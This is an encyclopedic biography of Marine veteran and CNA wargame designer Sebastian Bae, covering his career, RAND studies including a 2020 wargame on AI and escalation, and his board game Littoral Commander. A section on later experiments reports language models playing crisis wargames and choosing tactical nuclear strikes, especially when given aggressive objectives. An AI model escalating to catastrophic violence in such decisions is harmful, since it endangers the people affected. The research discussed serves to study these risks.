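# Sebastian Bae: Marine veteran, wargame designer and CNA research analyst

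## Career: from the Marine Corps infantry to CNA

Sebastian J. Bae designs wargames for the US military. He is a senior game designer at CNA, a nonprofit research organisation that runs the Center for Naval Analyses for the US Navy and Marine Corps. He also teaches a graduate course on wargame design at Georgetown University as an adjunct assistant professor. After serving in the Marine Corps infantry, he earned two degrees, did some freelance reporting from Iraq, and worked at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory and RAND before joining CNA. In a September 2026 podcast interview, University XP's *Sebastian Bae on Littoral Commander*, he said that he leads two portfolios at CNA, one on warfighting in the Indo-Pacific and one on games about allies and partners. Littoral Commander is a commercial board game he designed, which military units also use for teaching.

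### Wargames and the organisations that run them

A wargame is a representation of conflict in which people make decisions and a set of rules or a referee determines the results, a process wargamers call adjudication. A computer model of combat, by contrast, can run without players. Appleget, Kline and Burks, writing for CIMSEC, an online forum on maritime security, complain that too many people in the US Department of Defense confuse the two and expect a wargame to produce quantitative analysis. They cite the definition in US joint doctrine, in which people "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". Bae (2018), in *Just Let Them Compete*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, similarly defined wargames as games that simulate some aspect of warfare to analyse how people decide.

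An analytical wargame is used to study a research question, such as how a new weapon changes commanders' choices, and produces a finding for whoever commissioned it. An educational wargame is meant to teach players through their own decisions. Bae used this distinction when he introduced Georgetown students to wargaming at a workshop in September 2023, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Thinking Like a General*. Appleget, Kline and Burks add a third category, experiential wargames. Bae's career has included both analytical and educational work. He told University XP that the "vast majority" of CNA's games are analytical, and that players across the defence sector are mostly officers, many of them majors and above. His board game and his teaching are educational, and he traces his wish to get games down to the lower ranks to his years as an enlisted man.

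RAND, like CNA, is a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the armed services. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, at Quantico in Virginia, is part of the Marine Corps. It tests new concepts and runs wargames.

### Service, study and reporting

According to his biographies, Bae served six years in the Marine Corps infantry, deployed to Iraq in 2009, and was discharged as a sergeant. The biographies describe his service in almost the same words, and identical sentences appear in his Georgetown University faculty profile, *Sebastian Bae*, and beneath his 2018 essay. They probably all draw on a single text that he supplied, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than independent accounts would be. None gives the year he enlisted or the year he left.

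After the Marines, he earned a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in security studies at Georgetown. According to his online portfolio, Clippings.me's *Sebastian Bae*, he specialised there in violent non-state actors and counterinsurgency. The portfolio includes his article in a Georgetown student journal on the Tamil Tigers, the insurgents whom the Sri Lankan army defeated in 2009. Bae objected that counterinsurgency research explains such defeats by the state's strategy, and he instead examined the collapse of the Tigers' own organisation.

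Bae told University XP that he went to Berkeley after leaving the Marine Corps, and in the portfolio he also places his Georgetown degree after his service. Neither account dates either degree, so this order relies on his own statements.

He also tried to make a living as a writer. According to the portfolio, he was a columnist for Best Defense, a section of *Foreign Policy* magazine. One of his pieces for the magazine covered three organisations and businesses through which American veterans hoped to give back to the countries where they had served. He later went to Iraq as a freelance correspondent for the magazine and covered the Islamic State's push around Mosul and Erbil. He fell badly ill on that trip and remembers thinking that there had to be easier careers with decent pay and health insurance.

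### Entry into wargaming

He applied for a job at the Warfighting Laboratory, not far from his home in Washington. As he recalls the advertisement, the Laboratory wanted a wargame designer and analyst who knew the Marine Corps, could do analysis, and knew games. He had been a sergeant, had the Georgetown degree, and played games, but he had never designed one professionally. He told University XP that in his first week in the Laboratory's Wargaming Division, his boss dropped three books on his table and said he would start designing his first game in a few weeks.

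Bae's earlier accounts differ a little. In an interview for Audacy's *Former Marine invents war game to cultivate tactical thinking in the Corps*, some years before the podcast, he said that the Laboratory first hired him as a scenario writer and analyst for other people's games, and that he learned design there. In the 2018 essay he wrote that his national security writing and his Marine background had got him the job. The accounts are compatible, because a scenario writer sets out the players' starting situation, the part of a wargame nearest to journalism, and a recruit with that task could easily have had a design of his own within weeks. But he mentions answering an advertisement for a designer only in the 2026 interview. The older accounts, which are closer to the event, describe a writer who became a designer.

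It is also unclear who paid him. Bae wrote in 2018 that civilian contractors were the Wargaming Division's main designers and analysts, while uniformed officers served as action officers, the staff who see a project through. He did not say whether he had been a contractor himself.

Bae has always maintained that his lack of training was ordinary. He told University XP that engineers go to engineering school but wargaming had no equivalent, so people came to it from other fields. He pointed to his colleagues at CNA, who include PhDs in mechanical engineering, chemical engineering and physics as well as people from the humanities and security studies. According to the 2018 essay, the military had no occupational specialty for wargamers and universities had no degree in the subject, so most professionals were hobby board gamers with a background in political science, military planning or operations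 research. Officers were no more likely to arrive trained, because they changed posts every two or three years, the promotion system rewarded varied experience over a niche skill, and the Wargaming Division had no authority to screen or request the officers it received.

Courses existed by then, and Bae listed several, at the Naval War College, the Naval Postgraduate School and elsewhere. But he found no route from a course to a job, and he thought a course would not have been enough anyway. In Wild Blue Yonder's *Mr. Sebastian Bae on Wargaming*, a 2022 interview at the US Air Force's Air University, he said that even a graduate of his own Georgetown class could not walk into CNA and design a game alone on a million-dollar budget. New designers need a long apprenticeship in handling sponsors, timetables and money.

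Bae bases this account on his own observation rather than a survey of how wargamers entered the profession, and he has an interest in the matter because he teaches the kind of course he describes as scarce. The claim is still plausible, because the hiring he describes at the Laboratory makes sense only if trained applicants were scarce. He thinks the situation has improved since. By 2026 he could name courses at King's College London, University College London, MIT and Stanford as well as his own, though he called the resulting pipeline "still not really firm".

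### Dating the years at RAND

Bae went from the Laboratory to RAND, where he designed wargames and worked as an analyst. The bylines of his October 2018 essay and of *What Strategic Decisions on the Horizon...*, a short commentary on wargaming and defence planning that RAND posted on 3 August 2020, describe him as a defense analyst at RAND. In the University XP interview, he said he was there for "about five to six years" but did not say when he started or left.

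The end date of Bae's time at RAND is easier to find than the start date. Bae and Kearney (2021) published an article on wargaming in tactical units on 8 March 2021 in *War Room*, the online journal of the US Army War College, and the author note still listed Bae as a RAND analyst. His earliest dated affiliation with CNA is in the Fall 2021 issue of Marine Corps University Press' *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, which lists him as a game designer and research analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses. He therefore changed employers in 2021, most likely between the spring and the autumn, although that window could shift slightly because author notes can lag behind events by weeks or months.

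Five to six years earlier puts his start at RAND between spring 2015 and autumn 2016. Does that leave enough time for everything he did before RAND?

These dates only just fit together. If he came home from Iraq and left the Marine Corps in 2009, early enough to begin at Berkeley that autumn, a four-year bachelor's degree would have lasted until 2013 and a two-year master's until 2015. The reporting trip and all his time at the Laboratory would then have to fit into little more than a year. If he left the Marines in 2010, he would have finished the master's in the summer of 2016, leaving a few months at most. The dates fit easily if he finished at Berkeley in two or three years, as a student who arrives with credits from another college can. No published biography settles whether he did.

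The Iraq trip also helps date Bae's time at the Laboratory, since he says that job came afterwards. The Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014 and advanced towards Erbil that August, so he is very unlikely to have been covering its push before the middle of 2014. If he moved to RAND by the autumn of 2016, he spent at most a little over two years at the Laboratory, or about one if he moved in 2015. He may instead have meant the Iraqi campaign to retake Mosul, which began in October 2016, though this is less likely. In that case he could not have reached RAND before 2017, and his stay there would shorten to about four years.

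The best estimate is that Bae started in 2016, which assumes five years rather than six. The dated bylines cover two years and five months, from October 2018 to March 2021, and the rest depends on a round figure that he gave in conversation five years after he had left. He may have been counting loosely or including some of his time at the Laboratory. The years of his enlistment, his discharge, his two degrees and his arrival at the Laboratory are unknown, as are the exact dates he joined RAND and CNA.

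Bae's accounts of his RAND work also differ. Biographies from that period mention strategy and doctrine for the Army and the Marine Corps, but in the 2026 interview he said he had worked for the Army and the Air Force. Both could be true if he moved between projects, and his publications from those years include work on Marine Corps wargaming.

### Where the biographies disagree

Some of the remaining conflicts come from outdated profiles. The Cipher Brief's *Sebastian J. Bae*, an undated contributor page on a national security news site, still lists him at RAND, and his Georgetown profile still uses his wording from RAND about the Army and the Marine Corps. CNA's version names the Navy and the Marine Corps, which fits the services CNA works for.

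Sources disagree about the subject of his first degree. *Sebastian Bae*, his staff page at CNA, lists a bachelor's degree in peace and conflict studies, but Bae told University XP that he had studied political science. A written list of degrees is usually better evidence than a passing remark, and he might have said "political science" as shorthand for listeners unfamiliar with the other subject. He could also have studied both. Peace and conflict studies is the safer answer unless Berkeley or Bae says otherwise.

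His title at CNA varies more across sources. He was a game designer and research analyst in 2021 and in the 2022 Air University interview, and CNA's staff page still listed him as a research analyst in May 2025. But Kerg introduced him as a senior game designer and research scientist in *Sea Control 584*, a podcast on wargaming in the Pacific, and University XP called him a "senior game designer" in September 2026. A promotion and an outdated staff page would explain the difference, but CNA has not published a promotion date. Bae said in 2022 that people in the field already regarded him as a senior designer, one of perhaps a handful under 40.

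The same staff page is also out of date in listing him as a nonresident fellow of the Brute Krulak Center for Innovation and Creativity at Marine Corps University. The centre welcomed him as a current fellow in the notes to *Fleet Marine Force*, an undated podcast recorded after he had joined CNA. But he was a "former" fellow in the biography for *Taking the Golf Out of Gaming with Sebastian Bae*, an Army Mad Scientist podcast released in October 2024, and University XP used the same word two years later. His name is also missing from the Krulak Center's own list of nonresident fellows. The fellowship had ended by October 2024, but CNA's page still showed it as current at least seven months later.

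## RAND research on Marine Corps wargaming and on AI in conflict

Bae co-wrote several reports at RAND. According to the book catalogue Bookque, they include studies of which units should join the new Space Force, long-running disputes over the Air Force's roles and missions, and US ground forces in four battles against the Islamic State. The first two fit his recollection of working for the Air Force. Two others are closer to his later career. One advised the Marine Corps on running wargames, and the other used a wargame to study how artificial intelligence might affect a military crisis.

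### Advice to the Marine Corps

In RAND's *Next-Generation Wargaming for the U.S. Marine Corps*, Wong, Bae and colleagues (2019) studied other organisations' wargaming centres to learn which features, tools and practices the Marine Corps could adapt, and how it should build up its own wargaming.

The Marine Corps was already planning a dedicated wargaming centre. William Lademan, technical director of the Warfighting Laboratory's Wargaming Division, briefed the head of the service on the idea in May 2015, according to the Marine Corps Gazette (2018). The planners wanted to increase the number of wargames from 11 a year to 20 and to handle top secret material. In 2017 the Marine Corps' Operations Analysis Division commissioned a RAND study of the service's wargaming from Yuna Wong, Elizabeth Bartels and Bae, a year before Bae's earliest dated RAND byline. The study was probably an earlier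 stage of the 2019 report. Bae also knew the customer because he had worked in the Wargaming Division.

The 2017 study listed six uses for wargames:

- developing concepts
- developing and analysing combat capabilities
- exploring science and technology
- engaging senior leaders in strategic discussion
- supporting operational decisions and plans
- education

Wong and colleagues then worked out which tasks each type of game involves, so the Marine Corps could see when a given tool would be useful.

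They gathered information through research and interviews at various wargaming centres. Some centres had only shared conference rooms or classrooms, while others had their own buildings, server rooms or video studios. Staff at all of them stressed the importance of being able to rearrange their space. Defence wargamers used much less technology than commercial game companies, partly because government security rules made commercial games hard to use. Staff also said that a game had the most impact as part of a series or a longer cycle of research.

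Wong and colleagues set out three courses of action, each building on the one before:

- **Low-resourced:** The Marine Corps would improve its processes and the skills of its existing staff, quickly and at little cost. Recommendations that fit this description include formal teaching in game design and adjudication, fast games for small groups, and materials for making or modifying board games.
- **Medium-resourced:** It would add people and equipment, with more time, research and uncertainty. Suitable recommendations include hiring programmers, social scientists and wargame designers, setting up a separate computer network for wargaming, and buying software for data capture and a large-format printer for maps.
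- **High-resourced:** It would construct specialised facilities and might have to reorganise or change policy. The recommendations for new space include movable walls and furniture, separate work areas for staff teams, and a reference library.

Lademan told the Gazette that military construction takes years, so technology chosen for a new centre could be obsolete by the time it opened. Starting with staff training and better processes would help in the meantime, whatever equipment the Marine Corps eventually bought.

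The recommendations are based mostly on professional opinion. Interviews can show what wargaming centres do and what their staff think works, but not whether better-equipped centres produce better findings. People who run such centres also have some interest in saying that wargaming deserves more money.

The Marine Corps went ahead with its building at Quantico, now the General Robert B. Neller Center for Wargaming and Analysis. According to Shephard Media's *New rules*, the centre was planned to host up to 20 games a year, with as many as 250 participants each, and was on track to begin operating in fiscal year 2026. The idea for the centre predates the RAND report, though the report may have influenced the details.

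### The 2020 wargame on AI and escalation

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), nine RAND authors examined what might happen when machines make some of the decisions in a conventional conflict. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act because the losses or risks would be too great. It depends on each side understanding the other's signals, which is already difficult between people. The authors wanted to know whether machines might miss those signals or act too quickly for people to intervene.

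Wong was the lead author and Bae is the last of the nine listed. RAND's description of the report does not list each author's contribution. Wong and John Yurchak come first, the next five authors are in alphabetical order, and Benjamin Harris and Bae follow out of sequence. This may mean that Harris and Bae had smaller roles, but RAND does not explain the order. The conclusions are the whole team's, so the report is not evidence of Bae's personal views on AI.

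Wong described the scenario in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed too.

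A December 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the game move by move. It also explains the usual terms for how much control people keep over an autonomous system. A human "in the loop" makes the final decision. A human "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can step in. With humans "out of the loop", the machine decides alone.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to operate fully autonomously, but China only watched.

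Next, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand why, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and ship-launched drones to stop Japanese civilian ships from leaving port. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

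Nobody had died up to this point. Japan and the United States then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which suffered damage and casualties despite their missile defences. The fleets withdrew beyond missile range, and China declared victory. The game ended there, but the US side said it would otherwise have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

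Before the game, Wong and her colleagues had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. She said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", and the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

This is an example of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows worse because one side's deliberate act has an unintended effect on the other. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, but the attacks led its opponents to sink a crewed submarine.

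RAND attributed inadvertent escalation in the game to the speed of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article emphasises the difficulty of understanding why the machines acted as they did and the low psychological barrier to attacking something with no crew. Its account of the moves supports these causes better than it supports speed. The one-ship blockade confused the Americans because they could not tell what it was for, and Japan and the United States seem to have deliberated before sinking the submarine.

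### Crewed systems, signals and the limits of one game

RAND concluded from the game that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that a country has a strong motive to retaliate when its crew is killed but can more easily accept losing a drone. Uncrewed systems are therefore less likely to provoke a war but more tempting to attack.

The authors also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker security commitment. Both findings could be true if allies care mainly about how much military power is present while adversaries think about the lives at risk. But the authors warned that autonomous systems could affect how well the United States can reassure its allies.

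Players also signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. Putting a missile defence system under full machine control could deter an attacker by removing the person who might hesitate to fire. But an opponent cannot easily see a software setting, so someone has to announce the change and the opponent has to believe it. China did not respond to the Senkaku exercise, and may or may not have understood the signal. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

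According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, the researchers thought escalation was less likely when people made most of the decisions and machines made up most of the forces in the field. Japan and the United States mainly followed this pattern. China did roughly the reverse, relying on AI for many decisions while still putting crews in danger. This made escalation more likely and mistakes more serious, but it let China take the initiative while its opponents reacted.

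One game cannot establish that these combinations of humans and machines caused the difference, because the two sides also had different players and aims. China's opening demand could have led to escalation even if people had made every decision. A stronger test would repeat the scenario many times and swap the combinations between the sides.

Another weakness is that the game had to rely on assumptions about how the machines would act, because neither China nor the United States had deployed autonomous forces on this scale by 2020. It therefore provides better evidence about how people might respond to confusing machines than about how real machines would behave.

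An exploratory game can reveal a possibility that its designers had overlooked. Wong cited the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. This game produced a plausible route from attacks on empty ships to human deaths, but it could not show how likely that route was. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended more wargames with other scenarios.

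Bae made a similar point about wargames in general in his 2022 Air University interview. He said a game about a war with China can show "one possibility", but a single data point lets you draw a line in any direction. He thought the value lay in having players examine the reasoning behind their decisions.

The wargames behind CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* were closer to a controlled experiment. In early 2023 the Washington think tank ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. Random assignment makes it easier to attribute differences in their decisions to that information rather than to who was playing. People still made the decisions, though, and the games tested their reactions to a rival's AI.

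### Later experiments with AI players

Researchers can now see how an AI would play by giving a crisis scenario to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, and recording its decisions. Some of the results are alarming. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report in their essay *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models used tactical nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time in simulations by Kenneth Payne.

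League and Dawson expected to see similar behaviour when they ran their own game about two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They tried three versions:

1. The AI players chose their own goals. They avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations.
2. One country, Red, received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.
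3. Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than a model's general disposition, may cause escalation. If so, earlier studies might have measured the effect of their own rules and instructions.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a different explanation in an essay for War on the Rocks. They argue that the texts used to train language models contain a great deal about coercion and nuclear strategy and relatively little about de-escalation. They also suggest that nuclear strategists may have a responsibility to consider how their writing could shape AI systems.

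The Livermore result counts against the simplest form of this argument, because a model that was always biased toward escalation should have escalated in the first two versions as well. But the training texts could still matter, since a model might behave cautiously until it receives an ambitious goal and then use what it has learned about coercion to achieve it.

League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times and cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in more than one way. For example, their players could write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying both the type of move and whether the game assigns a goal. That would separate the two effects for that model, but finding out whether the result was general would require testing other models.

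League and Dawson point out that all copies of a model share the same biases, so running a game a thousand times can give a very precise answer that is still wrong. Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

Other exercises also complicate the idea that AI is naturally aggressive. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), written by a George Mason University team for the National Security Institute, compared human and AI versions of the US National Security Council in a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis. The humans tended to escalate and signal that they were willing to confront China directly. The AI was more defensive and tried to limit the confrontation. Its priorities also stayed much the same throughout, while the humans shifted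 their attention from immediate provocations to wider strategy.

The National Security Institute has since used an AI to play Russia in a wargame about an Arctic conflict with NATO, described in *Playing the Adversary* (2026). The researchers wanted to test whether the AI could pursue consistent goals over several turns and behave in ways that experts would find realistic. They also limited its ability to escalate, so any restraint it showed could have come from those limits rather than from the model.

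Worman and Rooney (2025), two political scientists at RAND, are sceptical of using AI in this way. They think it can help wargamers when there are clear measures of success and other methods to check the results. But they warn that using AI to impersonate an enemy decision-maker risks creating a "dangerous mirage of knowledge". An AI opponent can sound convincing to experts without making the choices a real Russian leader would make.

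These experiments test only part of the 2020 report's argument. Their AI players act as national leaders or advisers over a series of turns, so they provide little evidence about weapons that react faster than people can, but they provide some about de-escalation. RAND expected machines to be bad at understanding human attempts to calm a conflict, yet League and Dawson's models found ways to avoid war in two of their three versions. But those models were playing against other models and might still misread a human opponent.

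### Bae's own statements on AI

Bae made his clearest statement on AI in his own name in his 2018 essay, before the escalation report. He proposed an online library of approved wargames that service members at different bases could play against each other. Military planners would collect data from the games and use AI and data analytics to find out which tactics worked best in particular scenarios. They could also identify players who were unusually creative problem-solvers.

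He compared the idea to a "21st century *Ender's Game*", after the science fiction novel in which a military school uses games to train gifted children as commanders. He noted that the Marine Corps was already experimenting with AI-assisted wargaming on an educational platform called Athena. He hoped a new generation of wargamers would help develop ways for humans and machines to work together.

In this proposal, people play the games and AI analyses the results, so the AI does not have to imitate a human commander. The results would still depend on the game's rules. A tactic might win repeatedly because it exploits a flaw in the game, and a talented player might only be good at finding such flaws. Planners would need to test promising tactics in other games or exercises before relying on them.

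Data on wins and losses would also miss some of what Bae considers most useful. In the 2022 Air University interview, he described two Marines who had attended the same lectures but handled their aircraft carriers differently in a game. One stayed back because he feared Chinese missiles, and the other accepted the risk and moved in. The aggressive approach worked better that time, but Bae said that patience might be right in another context. The players explained their reasons in the debrief, and a record of their moves could not have shown those reasons.

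There is less evidence of his more recent views. According to the notes to his October 2024 interview with Army Mad Scientist, he discussed "various technology evolutions", but the notes attribute no position on AI to him. Rwizi's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 3)* includes a thread Bae posted in 2025 in a list of ten notable items on the subject, but gives only its opening words, "Let's talk AI and wargaming."

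## Littoral Commander and the work at CNA

In his two portfolios at CNA, Bae mostly designs analytical wargames for the Navy and Marine Corps. He told University XP that these games usually feed into a longer research programme. He mostly prepares the games, runs them for others and analyses the results, though people assume he plays them all day.

Most professional games are made to order. At the 2023 Georgetown workshop, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review, Bae said that designers tailor a game to the client's questions, and that the research, literature review and design take a long time. He thought wargames suited questions about decisions but could not show, for example, how well an air defence missile would perform against an intercontinental missile.

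Very little of this work is public. Bae described his portfolios to University XP without naming a game, a sponsor or a finding, so outsiders cannot assess his CNA games the way they can assess the RAND game on AI.

In posts from May 2025, Bae wrote that CNA had designed "Decision Forcing Cases" for the Law of Naval Warfare Academy, a course for international participants run by the US Naval War College. In each case, participants decide what to do in a specific situation and explore how their choice fits the law of naval conflict. According to the Naval War College's *Stockton Center for International Law Hosts International Naval Warfare Workshop in Portugal*, students work through tabletop scenarios in small groups. That year's programme covered threats to submarine cables and narrow shipping routes, but Bae did not say which sessions used CNA's cases.

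His best-known game, Littoral Commander: Indo-Pacific, is not a CNA product. He told Audacy that neither CNA nor the government had sponsored it, and the rulebook describes it as his own intellectual property.

### From Fleet Marine Force to publication

"Littoral" means on or near a coast. Bae designed Littoral Commander in 2020 and originally called it Fleet Marine Force, a name for the Marine forces that serve with the Navy. He told Grant in *Interview with Sebastian Bae, Designer of Littoral Commander* (2022) that it was a "pandemic quarantine pet project" for military units.

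He wanted Marines to understand Force Design 2030, a reorganisation of the service under its commandant, General David Berger. The plan introduced the Marine littoral regiment, a unit with long-range missiles, air defences and sensors for fighting along contested coasts.

Bae writes in *Designer Diary* that the first prototype took about six months and that he made most of it in PowerPoint. He then tested the game in person and online with analysts, service members and hobbyists, and collected 252 responses to a questionnaire. He was also making copies on his kitchen table. About 64 had gone to Marine units when he spoke to Audacy, and in February 2022 he told Grant that units had received more than 90 prototypes. Military schools were also using the game by then.

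Bae had to rename the game before it could go on sale because the Marine Corps owns the trademark on "Fleet Marine Force" and would not let him use it. He told Grant that many publishers had no interest in an educational game for the military, but the Dietz Foundation, a publisher with an educational focus, accepted it.

Sources date the published game to either 2022 or 2023, but 2023 fits the evidence better. In February 2022 the game was available only for pre-order, and Bae expected the first copies at the end of that year or early in the next. *Wargame SITREP 230507 N7 Design* (2023), a Rocky Mountain Navy hobby blog post, shows that the blogger had a copy by 7 May 2023. In July 2023 Bae wrote that the game had taken three years of work before its commercial release, which fits a project begun in 2020. The earlier date probably comes from the pre-order campaign, and the publisher's product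 number also begins with 2022.

### Finding and hitting a target

The game teaches a sequence that the US military abbreviates to F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A force detects an enemy, determines its position, follows it, chooses how to attack, attacks, and checks the result. The attack could be a missile fired at a ship or a cyberattack on a command post.

In Littoral Commander, two teams of up to three players command American and Chinese forces in 2040 or later. Their counters represent small ground units and individual ships, on maps of Okinawa, Taiwan, the Philippine island of Luzon and the Straits of Malacca. In the tutorial, the Chinese team has to get its ships through a strait near Luzon, and the American team has to stop them.

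Counters start face down, so an opponent cannot tell a missile battery from a decoy. Bae's rulebook lets players fire long-range weapons only at face-up units. A ship automatically reveals enemy surface ships within five hexes (six-sided map spaces), or about 100 kilometres. A ground unit can check one neighbouring land hex when it acts.

Firing also turns the attacker's counter face up, so players have to decide whether a target is worth risking a counterattack. They can hide a unit again, but this uses one of the three actions each player normally has per turn. Each turn represents about two hours, and a unit can act only once per turn.

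The game simplifies parts of the sequence. Turning over one counter covers both finding and fixing a target, and assessment is immediate because both sides see the dice.

Combat uses 20-sided dice. In the designer diary, Bae gives the example of a unit with a combat value of 12 and enough missiles for three dice. Each roll of 12 or less is a hit, so each die has a 60 per cent chance of hitting and the attack averages 1.8 hits. The defender rolls for interceptors in the same way, and each success cancels a hit. Missiles and interceptors are limited, so a defender can survive several attacks and then have nothing left to fire.

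Bae based this on the salvo model in *Fleet Tactics*, a book by the naval tactician Wayne Hughes. In its simplest form:

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

If six accurate missiles approach a fleet whose ships can each take two hits, and the defenders stop two of the missiles, the fleet loses two ships. Bae drew on the work of Trevor Dupuy, a military operations researcher, to set the combat values. He scored each weapon and added the scores to estimate how many casualties a unit could cause in a given time, then adjusted the values after tests and advice from experts.

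### Cards and terrain

Modern commanders can call on aircraft, satellites, hackers and information operations from outside their own units. Writing separate rules for each would have made the game much harder to learn, so Bae put most of these capabilities on cards. A player might use a card to send F-35s on a bombing raid or to jam an opponent, who then misses a turn.

The second printing has 244 cards in three decks. Before play, each team receives command points and uses them to choose cards worth one to five points each. Low-point cards include drones that a battalion might own, while five-point cards represent national assets or help from another service. A team with 15 points could choose three five-point cards or spread its points across cyber defence, air patrols and extra munitions. Teams lose any points left at the end of planning.

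The cards also let a teacher control the difficulty. Bae told University XP that players can use 20 cards in their first scenario instead of 100. He said he had taught the basic combat rules to ten-year-olds in less than 20 minutes.

Movement works on a similar principle, with detailed research behind a simple rule. Each hex is 20 kilometres across, and its colour shows how many movement points a unit needs to enter:

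| Colour | Cost |
|---|---|
| Blue or green | 1 |
| Yellow | 2 |
| Orange | 3 |
| Brown | 4 |
| Red | Impassable |

An infantry platoon with three points can cross three green hexes (1 + 1 + 1), or one green and one yellow (1 + 2), so rougher ground cuts its move from about 60 kilometres to 40. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, gives higher point values for several colours, including two for green. But the rulebook for the second printing and Bae's example in the University XP interview both give green a value of one.

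McKenzie Kramer, the team's geographer, calculated the costs in ArcGIS, a mapping program, using data on elevation, slope, vegetation, ground firmness, road quality and water depth. Players see the results only as a colour and a number.

### Complaints and independent reviews

Hobbyists have complained that the game does not recommend cards for each scenario. Bae told University XP that this would defeat "the whole purpose", because he wants players to make different choices and see what happens. He has run the game hundreds of times, and players still surprise him with new combinations.

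This works better in a classroom than at home. In *Preview*, Mitch Reed recalls taking no command-and-control cards in his first live test and losing badly to Bae. An instructor can explain such a mistake, but two beginners may not know what went wrong. Bae told Grant that he had deliberately included few rules that help a struggling side recover. A suggested set of cards for the first game would help beginners without implying that later scenarios have a correct answer.

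Reviewers have mostly praised how the game depicts modern war. Joseph Arnold, a master sergeant in the Illinois Army National Guard, reviewed it for the US Naval Institute and thought its greatest achievement was combining land, sea, air, space and cyber operations without slowing play. He also liked the influence meter, which tracks international support and reminds players that there are civilians on the map.

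Robert Engen, who uses wargames to teach military students, assessed the game's realism in *Wargame Review*, written for the Australian Army Research Centre. He thought it captured how sensors and long-range weapons affect movement. One of his players remarked that armies used to fire so they could manoeuvre, but "Now we manoeuvre to enable fire." Engen saw similar trends in Ukraine.

He also had two substantial criticisms. The reasons for some units' strengths and costs were unclear, and some cards, especially the cyber ones, seemed closer to science fiction than to current capabilities. One of Bae's playtesters similarly complained that long-range weapons were "too easy and too long-legged". Bae himself calls the game's submarines "cartoonishly simplified".

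Engen was already designing an Australian scenario when he wrote his review, and he later helped develop an official Australian expansion. Reed was a playtester, and Bae names him as a mentor. Arnold has no such obvious connection, but writes more about how well the game teaches than about whether its numbers are right. None of the three compared the game's combat results with data from real missile attacks.

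The reviewers' praise therefore supports using the game to discuss tactics more than to predict battles. Australia's Professional Wargaming Guild reached a similar view in The Cove, recommending it for education and training but not for policy or analysis. Engen, however, thought it could also test ideas about how to organise forces if the teams played in separate rooms, a referee controlled what each side knew, and someone checked the unit values openly and rigorously. Checking the values would matter most, because limiting what each team knows would not correct unrealistic values for a missile.

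### Military use and later versions

The Marine Corps has used the game in several of its schools. *Put Educational Wargaming in the Hands of the Warfighter* (Bae, 2023) lists the Expeditionary Warfare School, which teaches officers, and two courses at the College of Enlisted Military Education. Bae adds that tactical units were making "significant use" of the game.

Marine Corps University offers a digital version of Littoral Commander through its online wargaming system and has chosen it for the last of four qualifying rounds in the 2027 Commandant's Cup, a wargaming tournament. The round runs from 8 February to 8 March, and the qualifiers are open to as many as 1,000 players from the US and allied forces. Each player fights the same opponent twice, once from each side, so an unbalanced scenario should not decide the match.

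The game is also popular in the Army. In spring 2024, Army Mad Scientist asked wargamers for their ideas and experiences, and respondents cited Littoral Commander more than any other game. This shows that it was well known among people interested enough to reply, but not how many soldiers had played it or what they had learned from it.

According to the notes to Bae's Army Mad Scientist interview, the Air Force uses Littoral Commander to teach the F2T2EA sequence, and a German officer who encountered the game at the Expeditionary Warfare School adapted it into a version now used throughout the German Army. Navy Times' *What if Russia invades the Baltic* (2025) also lists Germany's armed forces among the game's users, along with the British and Australian armies and the Philippine Marine Corps. Neither source gives numbers for Germany, so "throughout" could mean anything from regular training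 to a copy in each major unit.

Engen and Wing Commander Scott Jenkinson developed Littoral Commander: Australia, which adds Australian forces. According to The Cove, the Army Battle Lab produced 350 copies of the original game and the expansion for selected units in the third quarter of 2025. The officer writing for The Cove still doubted that Littoral Commander was the best educational wargame for most of the Army's training schools.

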